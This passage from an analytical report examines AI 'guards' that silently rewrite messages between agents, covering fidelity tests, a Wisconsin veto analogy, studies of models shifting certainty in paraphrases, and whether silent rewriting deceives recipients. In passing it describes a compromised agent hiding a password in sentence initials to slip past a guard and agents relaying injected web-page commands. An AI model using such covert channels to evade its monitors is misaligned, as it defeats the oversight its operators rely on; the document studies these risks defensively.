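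The weaker standard, which accepts any rewrite that the original entails, is too permissive because it would stop a guard from strengthening a claim but not from weakening one. Suppose the buyer's agent wrote "We will take 500 units" and the guard delivered "We can probably take 500 units". The original entails the new version, because a buyer who certainly will take the units can take them, so the guard has not added a false statement. But the supplier would naturally infer that the buyer is unsure, since a buyer who was sure would have said so. Grice's work on conversation explains this inference by the expectation that speakers will be as informative as they can.

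The tests also need some adjustment for messages that aren't assertions, such as promises and offers. "We will take 500 units" has the same content whether it is a forecast or a promise, so comparing content can miss a change from one to the other. For these messages, a checker can compare what the sender would be free to do after sending each version. If the buyer goes to the rival on 20 February, it has broken no promise under the original message, but it may have broken one under the new message.

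Mathematics is a harder case because a theorem holds in every possible situation, so any two theorems pass both tests even if they are unrelated. When agents exchange proofs, a guard would have to compare the individual steps. The tests work best on ordinary claims about the world, but even there language models often miss a changed commitment when the surrounding text has also changed.

### Faults of form and faults of meaning

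There is a short argument that a guard can seldom rewrite a message faithfully:

1. A guard intervenes because of some feature of the message.
2. That feature lies either in the message's form or in its meaning.
3. To satisfy the policy, the guard has to remove the feature.
4. If the feature lies in the meaning, removing it changes the meaning.
5. A faithful rewrite leaves the meaning unchanged.

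**Conclusion:** a guard can rewrite faithfully only when the fault is one of form.

A guard can repair faults of form without changing what the sender meant. For example, an agent might write a date in a format that the recipient's software can't read, or leave a bracket out of a structured data file. But few operators install a guard mainly to fix such faults. Confidential prices, promises of guaranteed returns and planted commands are all faults of meaning.

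Premise 2 is too simple as it stands. In the hospital system, a patient's phone number was acceptable in a message to the outreach agent and forbidden in one to the planner. The fault lay in the combination of content and recipient. This doesn't help the defender of rewriting much, because the guard still had to take content out of the planner's copy. (It could have redirected the message instead, but then it wouldn't have been rewriting.)

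Premise 3 doesn't cover policies that require certain content, such as a risk warning in a message about investments. To enforce these policies, the guard adds words instead of removing them. Unless the recipient can tell that the guard added the warning, it seems to come from the sender, so the addition changes the meaning too.

Premise 4 is close to true by definition, but a message's meaning has several parts, and one can change without the others. Removing the $11.50 changes the factual content of the buyer's message but need not change the strength of the offer. The argument therefore shows only that no rewrite of a faulty meaning can be faithful in every respect. A careful rewrite can still preserve much more than a careless one, and an operator can check whether the guard preserved everything the rule didn't cover.

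### Mixed messages, mistakes, secrets and attacks

Many messages mix acceptable and unacceptable content. If the parts are independent, the guard can remove the unacceptable part and leave the rest intact. The buyer's offer, for example, makes sense without the rival's bid. But in "Buy this fund, because it is guaranteed to return 8%", the forbidden promise is the reason for the recommendation. If the guard deletes the promise, the recipient gets advice to buy with no reason, and if it supplies a better reason, it is writing a sales pitch the sender didn't make.

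A rewrite can correct an honest mistake. Suppose the buyer's agent has instructions to offer $12 but writes "$21". Changing the figure alters what the text means but restores what the agent was trying to say, so this case is an exception to the argument. The guard has to know the instructions to make this correction, because $21 looks like a reasonable price from the message alone.

If the agent wrongly believes that the warehouse can receive goods on 1 March, it meant exactly what it wrote. A corrected date might be true and save everyone trouble, but it would express the guard's belief under the agent's name. The stadium correction in the STAR experiments was of this kind.

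When a message leaks a secret, the problem is nearly always its meaning rather than its wording. The guard can replace the secret with a vaguer statement that the original entails, such as "we also have another offer", which removes content without inventing any. However, a compromised agent could also hide a password in the first letters of its sentences for an accomplice to read. A guard that reworded every sentence would probably destroy the code while keeping the visible message, even if it never found the code, whereas masking would require finding it first. This is perhaps the best case for a deep rewrite, although the guard would still have to preserve the visible message's commitments while changing nearly all its words.

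The guard can sometimes rewrite a hostile instruction as a report that keeps its content. Suppose an agent passes on a command from a web page to email the patient list to an outside address. The guard could deliver "The web page contained a command to email the patient list to an outside address." The recipient then learns about the command without being told to carry it out. If the agent copied the text without noticing the command, this version may even be closer to what it meant to do, which was to report what it had found. But if an attacker controls the agent, the command is what the agent was meant to send. The guard then has no reason to preserve its meaning, though an investigator would want a copy of the original.

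### When a rewrite suits the principal better

A defender of rewriting can reply that staying faithful to the agent is the wrong goal. The buyer's company adopted the rule on bid prices because it doesn't want suppliers to see them, so a message without the $11.50 serves the company's intent better than the one its agent wrote.

This is right about the $11.50, but it replaces the claim that the rewrite keeps the sender's meaning with the claim that the principal is entitled to change it. That may be a good enough justification, but only for changes that there is evidence the principal wants. The rule is evidence that the company wants to withhold bid prices, but not that it wants to drop "probably" and commit itself to 500 units.

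On that point the buyer's agent is likely to know more than the guard. It may have read the purchasing instructions and the supplier's earlier messages, while the guard may have only one message and one rule. The principal's authority therefore justifies only the smallest change that satisfies the rule, and it justifies even less when another company runs the guard. A marketplace that hosts both agents may have good reasons to enforce its own policy, but it can't assume that the buyer's company would have wanted the rewritten message.

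### New meaning from deletion alone

An operator can't keep a guard's changes small just by letting it delete words but not add them, as a dispute over Wisconsin's state budget shows.

Wisconsin's governor can veto parts of a spending bill and sign the rest into law. In 2023 the legislature passed a budget that raised the limit on school districts' revenue by $325 per pupil in each of two school years. Governor Tony Evers struck out words, digits and punctuation. According to CSG Midwest's *Extent of Wisconsin governors' veto authority again in hands of voters* (2026), the phrase "2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year" became "2023–2425". He added nothing to the text, but the increases now applied for 402 years instead of two.

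In *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the veto by four votes to three. Its precedents require the text left after a deletion to be a "complete, entire, and workable law" and to relate to the subject of the original bill. For the first requirement, the court looks only at the remaining text, not at how far the policy has changed. A law that raises a revenue limit until 2425 is complete and workable, and it still concerns school funding.

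Justice Brian Hagedorn argued in dissent that a veto is a power to refuse, not to create. He relied on a 1935 decision that, in his reading, let governors strike only separable parts of a bill. On that reading, a veto fails if the legislature would not have passed the remainder alone. He also cited Justice Connor Hansen's 1978 warning that a governor may not "write with his eraser".

A guard that rechecks its rewritten message against the policy is applying something like the majority's test, since it checks whether the new text is acceptable, not whether the sender would have sent it. The dissent's test is closer to fidelity, and it also gives a sensible rule for mixed messages: remove the forbidden part only if the sender would have been willing to send the rest alone. The buyer's agent would probably have sent its offer without the rival's bid, but it might not have sent it without "if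 you deliver by 1 March".

Earlier Wisconsin vetoes were even closer to changing "can probably" to "will". In a case the court decided in 1976, a governor's deletions had made optional local referendums on tax increases compulsory. In the 1978 case, a bill would have let taxpayers give a dollar of their own money to a campaign fund. After the governor's deletions, they could direct the state to pay the dollar instead. Similarly, if a guard deletes "can probably" and the delivery condition from the buyer's message, the supplier reads "We take 500 units at $12", which is nearly a firm order.

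The court has allowed governors to write in a new figure only when they reduce an amount of spending. They may replace $350,000 with $250,000 because the smaller sum is part of the larger one. The taxpayers who challenged the 2023 veto argued that 402 years is not part of two years, but the court declined to extend the rule to lengths of time. The taxpayers' argument resembles the one-way entailment test, which lets an editor deliver less than the author said but not more.

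Wisconsin's voters first tried to limit how governors could delete text with the partial veto. In 1990 they banned striking letters to make new words, and in 2008 they banned combining parts of different sentences into a new one. Neither ban covered digits. In November 2026 they limited what the veto could produce, with 51% approving a ban on using it to introduce new taxes or fees (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). This ban would not have stopped an earlier governor, Scott Walker, from using the veto to stretch a one-year moratorium on certain school referendum requests to 1,000 years, because a moratorium is neither a tax nor a fee.

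An operator who limits a guard to deleting whole words would repeat the approach of 1990 and 2008. It would be more useful to limit how a deletion can change the message, for example with a rule that no deletion may make an offer firmer, longer or less conditional.

The comparison with Wisconsin has limits, because an agent whose guard silently rewrites its messages has no chance to object. The legislature had that chance, and the senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to vote. The governor also has a recognised power to change policy, and everyone can read the result.

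### What a guard cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on what any rewrite can achieve. Let S be the sender's state, meaning what the sender knows and intends. Let M be its message, and M′ the version the guard delivers. If the guard works from the message alone, then

> I(S; M′) ≤ I(S; M)

I(S; M) is mutual information, the amount by which reading M reduces uncertainty about S. The formula, known as the data-processing inequality, means that the recipient can learn no more about the sender from the guard's version than from the original.

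Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to compare one agent working alone with several that exchange messages. Their proof also applies to a guard. A supplier who had the original message M could run the guard's procedure on it, obtain the rewrite M′, and guess the buyer's true position as accurately as a supplier who had only M′. So the lowest possible error rate with M is never higher than with M′.

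Suppose the buyer is equally likely to be firm or tentative, and its agent writes "will" when the buyer is firm and "can probably" when it is tentative. The message then gives the supplier one bit of information, so the supplier can tell whether the buyer is firm. If the guard changes every message to "will", the supplier gets no information about the buyer's firmness and can guess it correctly only half the time.

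However, the inequality is not a complete test of fidelity. If the guard swapped the phrases every time, M′ would still contain the full bit, because a supplier who knew about the swap could reverse it, but a supplier who didn't know would misread the message every time. To keep the sender's meaning, a rewrite must preserve the information in a form the recipient can read in the ordinary way.

The limit applies only if the guard has just the message. A guard that also has the purchasing instructions can correct $21 to $12 and tell the supplier something about the buyer's intent that the original didn't. Similarly, *PACE* (2026) notes that several agents can get around the bound in Tran and Kiela's comparison when they have separate contexts or outside tools. General knowledge can also help, for example by letting a guard expand an abbreviation the recipient doesn't know.

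An overseer can also use its knowledge of the world to improve a message without revealing more about the sender. STAR's corrections gave the other agents more information about why the band needed electricity, but less about what the corrupted agent had argued.

The inequality also assumes a recipient that makes the best use of what it receives, and language models don't. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three reasons for a poor joint decision: the message discards essential information, nobody sends the relevant evidence, or the recipient has the information and fails to use it. A guard without outside knowledge can help only with the last. For example, it might move the delivery date to the top of a long message, where the supplier's agent is less likely to overlook it.

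Tran and Kiela predict that teams of agents become more competitive with a single agent as that agent gets worse at using a long or cluttered context. In their tests on questions that require linking several facts, a single agent did as well as or better than teams with the same reasoning budget, except when that budget was too small to be useful. These tests compare whole systems and don't measure what a guard loses, but they suggest that splitting work across messages can hurt performance, and that this loss can outweigh the benefit to a recipient that handles context poorly.

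Sending a message back also avoids the limit, because the buyer's agent still has its instructions and earlier work when it writes a second draft and can add information the first one lacked. It might write, "We need finance approval, but we can probably take 500 units at $12 if you deliver by 1 March." The supplier then learns more about the offer than it would have from the original, and the rival's price stays confidential.

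## How accurately language models rewrite

A guard that rewrites messages with a language model depends on the model to change only what the policy covers. Researchers have tested this skill mostly in other settings, by asking models to paraphrase, simplify or edit a text and then checking for changes nobody requested.

### Changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes like the one from the buyer's "can probably" to "will". They asked models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and hospital radiology reports. The models also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of The New York Times and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version, the original or the rewrite, stated the main finding with greater certainty. It saw each pair without labels, once in each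 order.

In one example, a radiologist named chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. The paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause, which could lead a doctor to start treating it too early.

Five models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased. For radiology paraphrases, the range was 24% to 38%. Rewriting the scientific findings in a newspaper's style raised the figure to as much as 75%. Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them.

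Belem and colleagues also ran two of the tasks on larger models:

| | Science as news: certainty changed | Of which strengthened | Radiology paraphrase: certainty changed | Of which strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-5.4 did worse than its mini version on both tasks, and it weakened scientific findings about twice as often as it strengthened them. An operator therefore has to test the model in its guard to learn which way that model tends to err.

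These percentages count slight shifts as well as clear ones. The 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 mini came closer to the average human judgment than a typical individual did, so it is reasonable to use it to judge the pairs, though not every sentence it marked as changed would mislead a supplier.

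Instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of changed paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of changed news versions from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty mainly balanced the errors, so that models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. That balance would do little to help the buyer's company, which needs its own offer to be rewritten accurately.

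Kaliutau cites a 2026 paper by Nnamdi and colleagues, *Epistemic erosion*, for evidence that model rewrites and summaries shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text. Nnamdi and colleagues class these shifts as a separate error from hallucination (making things up). The distinction is useful for guards because a check for invented facts alone could pass a rewrite that dropped a "probably".

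Language models may also have removed hedges from published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models became common. Words such as "may", "possibly" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" hardly changed. However, researchers may have changed how they write for other reasons.

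### Errors over many edits

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one original text, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After fifty, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after a hundred, the compensation went to a small car that had collided with a rock.

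The figure of 50,000 stayed the same through all 100 rounds, but the currency, the vehicle and the direction of payment changed, so a check that compared only the digits would have passed every version.

The models preserved the facts much better with French than with Thai, and they also lost information when simply rephrasing in English. They were small models from 2023 and 2024, so their rate of loss is weak evidence about current ones. Mohamed and colleagues reduced the loss with stricter instructions and a lower temperature, which makes the choice of each word less random. However, when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness altogether, their models changed the certainty of statements more often, mostly by increasing it. Lowering the temperature to preserve facts may therefore make models more likely to alter hedges.

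Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a larger test on much stronger models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation. To measure damage without paying experts to write correct answers, they used edits that can be undone. In one case, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one in date order. If the model made no mistakes, the result should match the original document.

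Each run consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks documents into their parts and compares them. A recipe's score, for instance, depends 40% on ingredients, 40% on steps and 20% on tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

The three best of the 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost an average of 25% of document content by the end, compared with about 50% across all models. Most models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the GPT models tools for editing files and running code made them slightly worse.

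Weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the leading models' errors were mostly changes that made the content wrong. Wrong content is more dangerous in a silent rewrite, because a recipient may notice a missing delivery date but has no reason to doubt a wrong one.

In its follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test rather than a measure of how deployed products perform, and notes that real systems can limit the damage by verifying edits and using specialised tools. The follow-up gives no scores for newer models, but scores had risen quickly, from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Newer models have since replaced the three leaders, so the 25% figure probably overstates the loss for today's best models.

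### Why similarity scores miss a lost "not"

The simplest way to check a rewrite is to measure how similar it is to the original. Consider a word-overlap score, which doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose an agent writes:

> The supplier is not able to deliver 500 units by 1 March.

If a guard drops "not", the new sentence means the opposite but shares 11 of the original's 12 words and scores 22/23, or 96%. A faithful paraphrase, "Delivering 500 units by 1 March is beyond the supplier", shares only eight words and scores 16/22, or 73%.

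More advanced scores, including the one in the RAIL Guard comparison, compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from each text. Related phrases, such as "able to deliver" and "can supply", can have similar embeddings. But losing one "not" or "may" might barely change the score, because it is a small part of the message.

Laban and colleagues compared several general-purpose measures, including a GPT 5.4 judge, with their specialised programs. The general measures accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores. An operator who knew only that a rewrite was "very similar" would know little about how much of the original content had survived.

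Combining two weak checks may help less than it seems to. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) used a language model to judge whether altered sentences kept their meaning, and compared its verdicts with two automatic scores. Embedding similarity tended to rise and fall with the verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57), so Tran concluded that it would add little independent confirmation. The number of characters changed correlated more weakly with the verdicts (−0.37). That count shows how much of the text a rewrite altered, but not whether the alteration mattered.

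### One changed qualifier in 80 passages

A language model that reads both versions should do better than a similarity score, and sometimes does. To test how far this depends on the text around the error, Kaliutau took 80 passages, each on a different topic, and changed one commitment in each. Forty of the changes affected how possible or necessary something was, 29 affected frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" becoming "all streams"), and 11 affected precision.

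Four models judged whether the altered passage kept the original's meaning, under three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** only the planted change differed from the original.
- **Rewrite:** another model call had also reworded the rest of the passage, while copying the sentence with the planted change word for word.
- **Checklist:** the judge saw the same rewrite, with instructions to check facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes. The instructions told it to reject changed certainty even if the gist matched.

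The correct verdict was always to reject. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved, out of the judgments it completed.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23.3 percentage points for GLM and 60.0 for DeepSeek, with the other two judges in between. The checklist then lowered the rate by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No judge approved an edit on its own but rejected it inside a rewrite.

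One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit because it altered the claim. It accepted the full rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and gave that shift as one of its reasons. DeepSeek could evidently detect the change without the checklist, but it treated the change as too small to matter in the full rewrite.

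Qwen showed the same pattern as DeepSeek. In 13 of its 27 wrong approvals of rewrites, its reasons contained both the old and the new qualifier, although a word match alone doesn't prove that the model was discussing the change. An operator could use this by asking the model only to list differences and letting a fixed rule decide which are acceptable.

Kaliutau's review of 24 rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20 of them, even though the instructions told the rewriting model, Gemma, to keep every claim and qualification. This is a discouraging result for Gemma, although only one reviewer assessed the rewrites. Some of the checklist's rejections may also have been responses to these other changes. In one passage, the planted error was also less clear because the sentence after the planted "always" gave an exception to it.

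The test also can't show how often the checklist would reject good rewrites. The acceptable versions that Kaliutau included differed from the original only in a heading, so they were easy for judges to approve. A guard that applied the checklist to every message might send back many harmless paraphrases. Five of the eight comparisons fell below the coverage that Kaliutau had set in advance because some responses were missing, but the missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any result.

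### What a better check compares

A better check is to extract the commitments from both texts and compare them one by one. The table compares the commitments in the buyer's original message with those in the guard's version, "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March". The policy forbids only disclosing the rival's price.

| What to compare | Original | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
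| Numbers and dates | 500, $12, 1 March, $11.50 | 500, $12, 1 March | Only the forbidden figure is gone |
| Names and roles | Buyer, supplier, another bidder | Buyer, supplier | Lost the rival, which the policy didn't require |
| Negation | None | None | Same |
| Certainty | "can probably" | "will" | Stronger |
| Scope | One order of 500 units | One order of 500 units | Same |
| Conditions | "if you deliver by 1 March" | A delivery date with no "if" | Lost |

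The guard should reject this rewrite because it changed three rows in ways the policy didn't require. The guard could then mask the $11.50 or send the message back.

Ordinary software can compare numbers and dates quite well, provided it recognises that "1 March" and "March 1st" are the same. Roles are harder to compare, as the lorry driver's fine showed. Certainty is harder still, because the software has to check what each hedge applies to as well as count the hedges. "We will take 500 units and can probably pay early" still contains "can probably", but the hedge now applies to the payment instead of the order.

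*Possible or Definite?* (2026) describes a check for clinical text that handles this problem. It pairs each expression of uncertainty with the finding it applies to, such as "possible" with "pneumonia". If the finding still appears in the rewritten text, the check records whether its uncertainty stayed the same, decreased, disappeared or grew. Applied to the buyer's message, the check would pair "probably" with taking the 500 units and record that the uncertainty had disappeared.

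A list like this can't capture everything. For example, no row in the table measures the pressure that the rival's bid put on the supplier. The two-way tests of meaning still apply, but it is easier to find a situation that separates the two versions once a program has identified the line that changed.

### How errors compound

Suppose each rewrite keeps all of a message's commitments 98% of the time, and that an error in one rewrite has no bearing on the chance of an error in another. The chance that all the commitments survive 20 rewrites is then

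> 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If each rewrite has a 98% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, a series of 20 rewrites will contain at least one error about one time in three. By 35 rewrites, the chance of having no errors falls below half. For a 95% chance of no errors in 20 rewrites, each one would have to be accurate about 99.7% of the time.

The 20 rewrites might involve one message rewritten by 20 guards in turn, or 20 messages in a negotiation, each rewritten once. The second case is much more likely in practice, but most experiments on repeated rewriting resemble the first.

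Assuming that errors are independent usually underestimates a single message's chance of surviving repeated rewrites. Suppose 90% of messages are so plain that the model never damages them, while the other 10% contain hedges and conditions that it damages a fifth of the time. The average success rate per rewrite starts at 98%, as before. After 20 rewrites, all of the plain messages are intact but about 1% of the difficult ones are, so the overall survival rate is 90%, compared with 67% if errors were independent. The buyer's message is one of the difficult ones, so its chance of surviving is about 1%.

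DELEGATE-52 shows a similar gap. If each round trip lost the same proportion of the remaining content as the first, the leading models would have ended up well below their measured scores:

| | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |

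The losses were also uneven. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of all the damage, and 38% of Gemini's runs had at least one such failure. Many documents stayed nearly whole while others suffered sudden, serious damage, so an operator who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that every document degrades slowly. An error in one commitment probably makes errors in others more likely, because a bad rewrite often changes several things at once.

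The effect of repeated paraphrasing on certainty varies by subject. Belem and colleagues found that when models paraphrased scientific findings five times in a row, most of the change in certainty happened in the first round. In radiology, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each round had made 20% of the remaining sentences more certain and no change had been reversed, the figure would have reached 67%. Still, there was little sign that later rounds restored the lost caution.

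In a negotiation, the calculation can be too optimistic because the parties act on the messages they receive. If the supplier accepts "We will take 500 units", every later message assumes an order the buyer hadn't placed. The guard could rewrite each of them perfectly and still carry the mistake forward. Kaliutau cites a study of similar errors among human writers. In that study, when a university's press release overstated a causal claim about health, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release had not.

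A rewriter's mistakes and its checker's can also be correlated, because a checking model similar to the rewriting model may overlook the same hedge that the rewriter treated as unimportant. If a guard makes a mistake in 2% of rewrites and its checker misses a quarter of mistakes, multiplying the two rates to get 0.5% may therefore understate how many get through. In Kaliutau's results, the judges missed far more errors when the surrounding text had changed, as it does in a deep rewrite, which is another reason to doubt the 0.5% estimate.

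### From laboratory rates to guards

None of these experiments measures how often a working guard changes a commitment. Kaliutau planted every error, so the counts measure how well models detect errors rather than how often they make them. Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences because they contained a hedge, but many messages between agents contain none. DELEGATE-52 used documents of several thousand tokens and included irrelevant files, and its tasks required major reorganisation.

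A typical message is much shorter, which should help. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 59.9% at 10,000 tokens. A guard that changes one sentence and uses ordinary code to copy the rest would do better still, because no model would rewrite the copied words.

Other differences put the guard at a disadvantage. The models in these tests were told to preserve meaning, whereas a guard's model is told to change something about the message. The newspaper task, which also required a new style, produced more changes in certainty than plain paraphrasing did. A compliance rewrite that has to sound professional might have a similar effect. None of these studies tested offers or promises, where a small change in wording can create an obligation.

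An operator that logs both versions of each message can measure its own error rate by taking a random sample of rewrites, having people compare the commitments line by line, and counting the changes that no rule required. It could also plant a few altered qualifiers in test messages, as Kaliutau did, to see how many its checker misses. The sample should include plenty of messages with hedges and conditions, because the error rate across mostly routine messages could be low even if the guard regularly turned tentative offers into firm ones.

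## Whether a silent rewrite deceives its recipient

Even a guard that kept every commitment intact would put the sender's name on words the sender didn't choose. A recipient that hasn't been told about the guard will probably take those words for the sender's own. Whether this counts as deception depends on what a name on a message conveys and on what the operator intended.

### Who is speaking

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Forms of Talk* (1981), split the idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chose the words and the sentiments they express. The principal is the party whose position the words state and who is committed to them. "Committed party" is a clearer name for the third role here, because an agent's words don't always commit its own principal.

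One person usually fills all three roles, but there are many exceptions. Goffman mentions people who read a prepared script aloud, and speakers who commit themselves to words that someone else wrote. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies the roles to a conversation in which Ann repeats something her husband Don said. Ann speaks the remark, but Don has to answer for it as its author. If Ann had misquoted him, he would have had to answer for words he never chose.

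| | Who delivers the words | Who chose them | Whose position they state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's original message | Buyer's agent | Buyer's agent | Buyer's company |
| A politician's scripted speech | Politician | Speechwriter | Politician |
| The buyer's message after a silent rewrite | Messaging software, under the buyer's agent's name | Guard, in whole or part | Buyer's company, as far as the supplier can tell |

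In both the speech and the rewrite, someone other than the named speaker chose the words. The difference is that a politician normally reads a speech before giving it, and adopts the speechwriter's words by giving it. The buyer's agent can't review or adopt the guard's words, because the guard rewrites the message after the agent has finished with it.

Some designs would mislead the sender as well. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six ways to interrupt an agent. One of them, "Modify", rewrites a proposed action or response and returns it to the agent "as if it had been the original". If a guard changed the buyer's message this way, the buyer's agent would continue as though it had made a firm offer. The two agents' records would agree, but both would be wrong about what the buyer's agent had written. Tallam's design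 does record every change, so an auditor could discover the rewrite later.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes another design, in which the guard delivers a cleaned message and, if the original needs correcting, sends feedback to the agent that wrote it. A sender that receives this feedback and doesn't object to the new version is a little more like the politician, although its silence is weak evidence that it agrees.

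### The argument that it deceives

The case against silent rewriting can be set out as follows:

1. A message delivered under a sender's name presents its wording as the sender's.
2. After a rewrite, at least some of the wording is the guard's.
3. The operator knows that its guard does this.
4. The operator expects the recipient to take the wording for the sender's, and doesn't correct it.

**Conclusion:** the operator deceives the recipient.

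The conclusion follows only under some definitions of deception, and it is even harder to call the rewrite a lie. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar tells another person something the liar believes is false, intending that person to believe it. An operator who never saw the buyer's message has no belief about whether the buyer will take 500 units. The definition also requires the addressee to be a person, so nobody can lie to a robot, though people can lie to each other through a machine such as a bank's cash dispenser.

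Deception fits a silent rewrite better than lying does. Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement. An unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring, and a sender's name on a message can work in much the same way. Deception also has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. If the supplier's agent suspects that someone else wrote the text, the operator hasn't deceived it about the author.

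The weak point is the word "intentionally". Under premise 4, the operator only *expects* a false belief, and people expect many results they don't intend. The buyer's company installed its guard to protect bid prices, and may never have thought about who suppliers believe wrote the messages.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a test from Ward and colleagues, which counts an outcome as intentional if it was the reason for choosing one course over another. The test is whether the alternative would have been just as good if the outcome were guaranteed either way. Here the outcome is the supplier's belief that the buyer's agent wrote the text, and the alternative to silence is some kind of notice. An operator who stayed silent to protect that belief would no longer mind giving notice if the supplier were certain to keep the belief anyway, so the false belief was intentional.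 An operator who stayed silent to save engineering work would still prefer silence, so the false belief was not intentional.

Using the same silent guard can therefore be deceptive in one company and merely careless in another. A careless operator becomes deceptive if it learns that suppliers are being misled and keeps the guard silent because they might otherwise ask questions.

Some definitions of deception don't require intention. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allow for unintentional deception. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses the term for signals from an AI system that lead a receiver to form incorrect beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. The rewritten offer plausibly qualifies if the supplier accepts it and the buyer gains, provided the buyer's side counts as part of the system. *From Deceptive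 Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a similar definition, on which an AI deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than truth. A guard that rewrites messages by policy does so systematically, and its goal is compliance. Such definitions are useful for finding harm, but they don't establish whether anyone is to blame for it.

### Ignorance and false belief

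A defender might say that the operator only withholds information from the supplier and doesn't deceive it. Some philosophers do separate the two, because not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. But *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin's view that withholding information can be deception if the uninformed person is misled into drawing a false conclusion.

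The four depths of change fall on different sides of this line:

| What the supplier's agent receives | What it doesn't know | What it is likely to believe wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| "…another bidder is at [PRICE REMOVED]" | The rival's price | Nothing, if the guard changed nothing else |
| The offer with the rival clause deleted | That there is a rival | That this is the whole message |
| "…we also have another offer" | The rival's price | That the buyer's agent chose to be vague |
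| "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March" | That there is a rival, and that the offer was tentative | That the buyer has made a firm offer |

Masking leaves the supplier ignorant of something it had no right to know. The vague version adds a small error, which could still matter if the supplier reads the vagueness as a bluff. The full rewrite gives the supplier a false belief about the deal itself. The argument is therefore much stronger against the full rewrite than against masking, even though all four versions protect the same price.

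### Objections to the premises

If the recipient knows that a guard edits everything, premise 1 fails, because the recipient can no longer tell from the sender's name who chose the wording. Similarly, the philosopher Thomas Carson describes two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and both know it. On his account, neither lies by saying "That is the highest I can go", because neither guarantees that it is true. Hugo Grotius held in the seventeenth century that nobody can lie to a person who has agreed to be told untruths.

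This reply works if the recipient knows that messages may be edited, and if what it knows covers the change. Negotiators expect the other side to exaggerate, but they don't usually expect a third party to turn a tentative offer into a firm one. The supplier's company may also have accepted terms of service that mention editing, while the instructions given to its agent, which reads the messages, do not. The company has then consented, but the agent still reasons from a false assumption.

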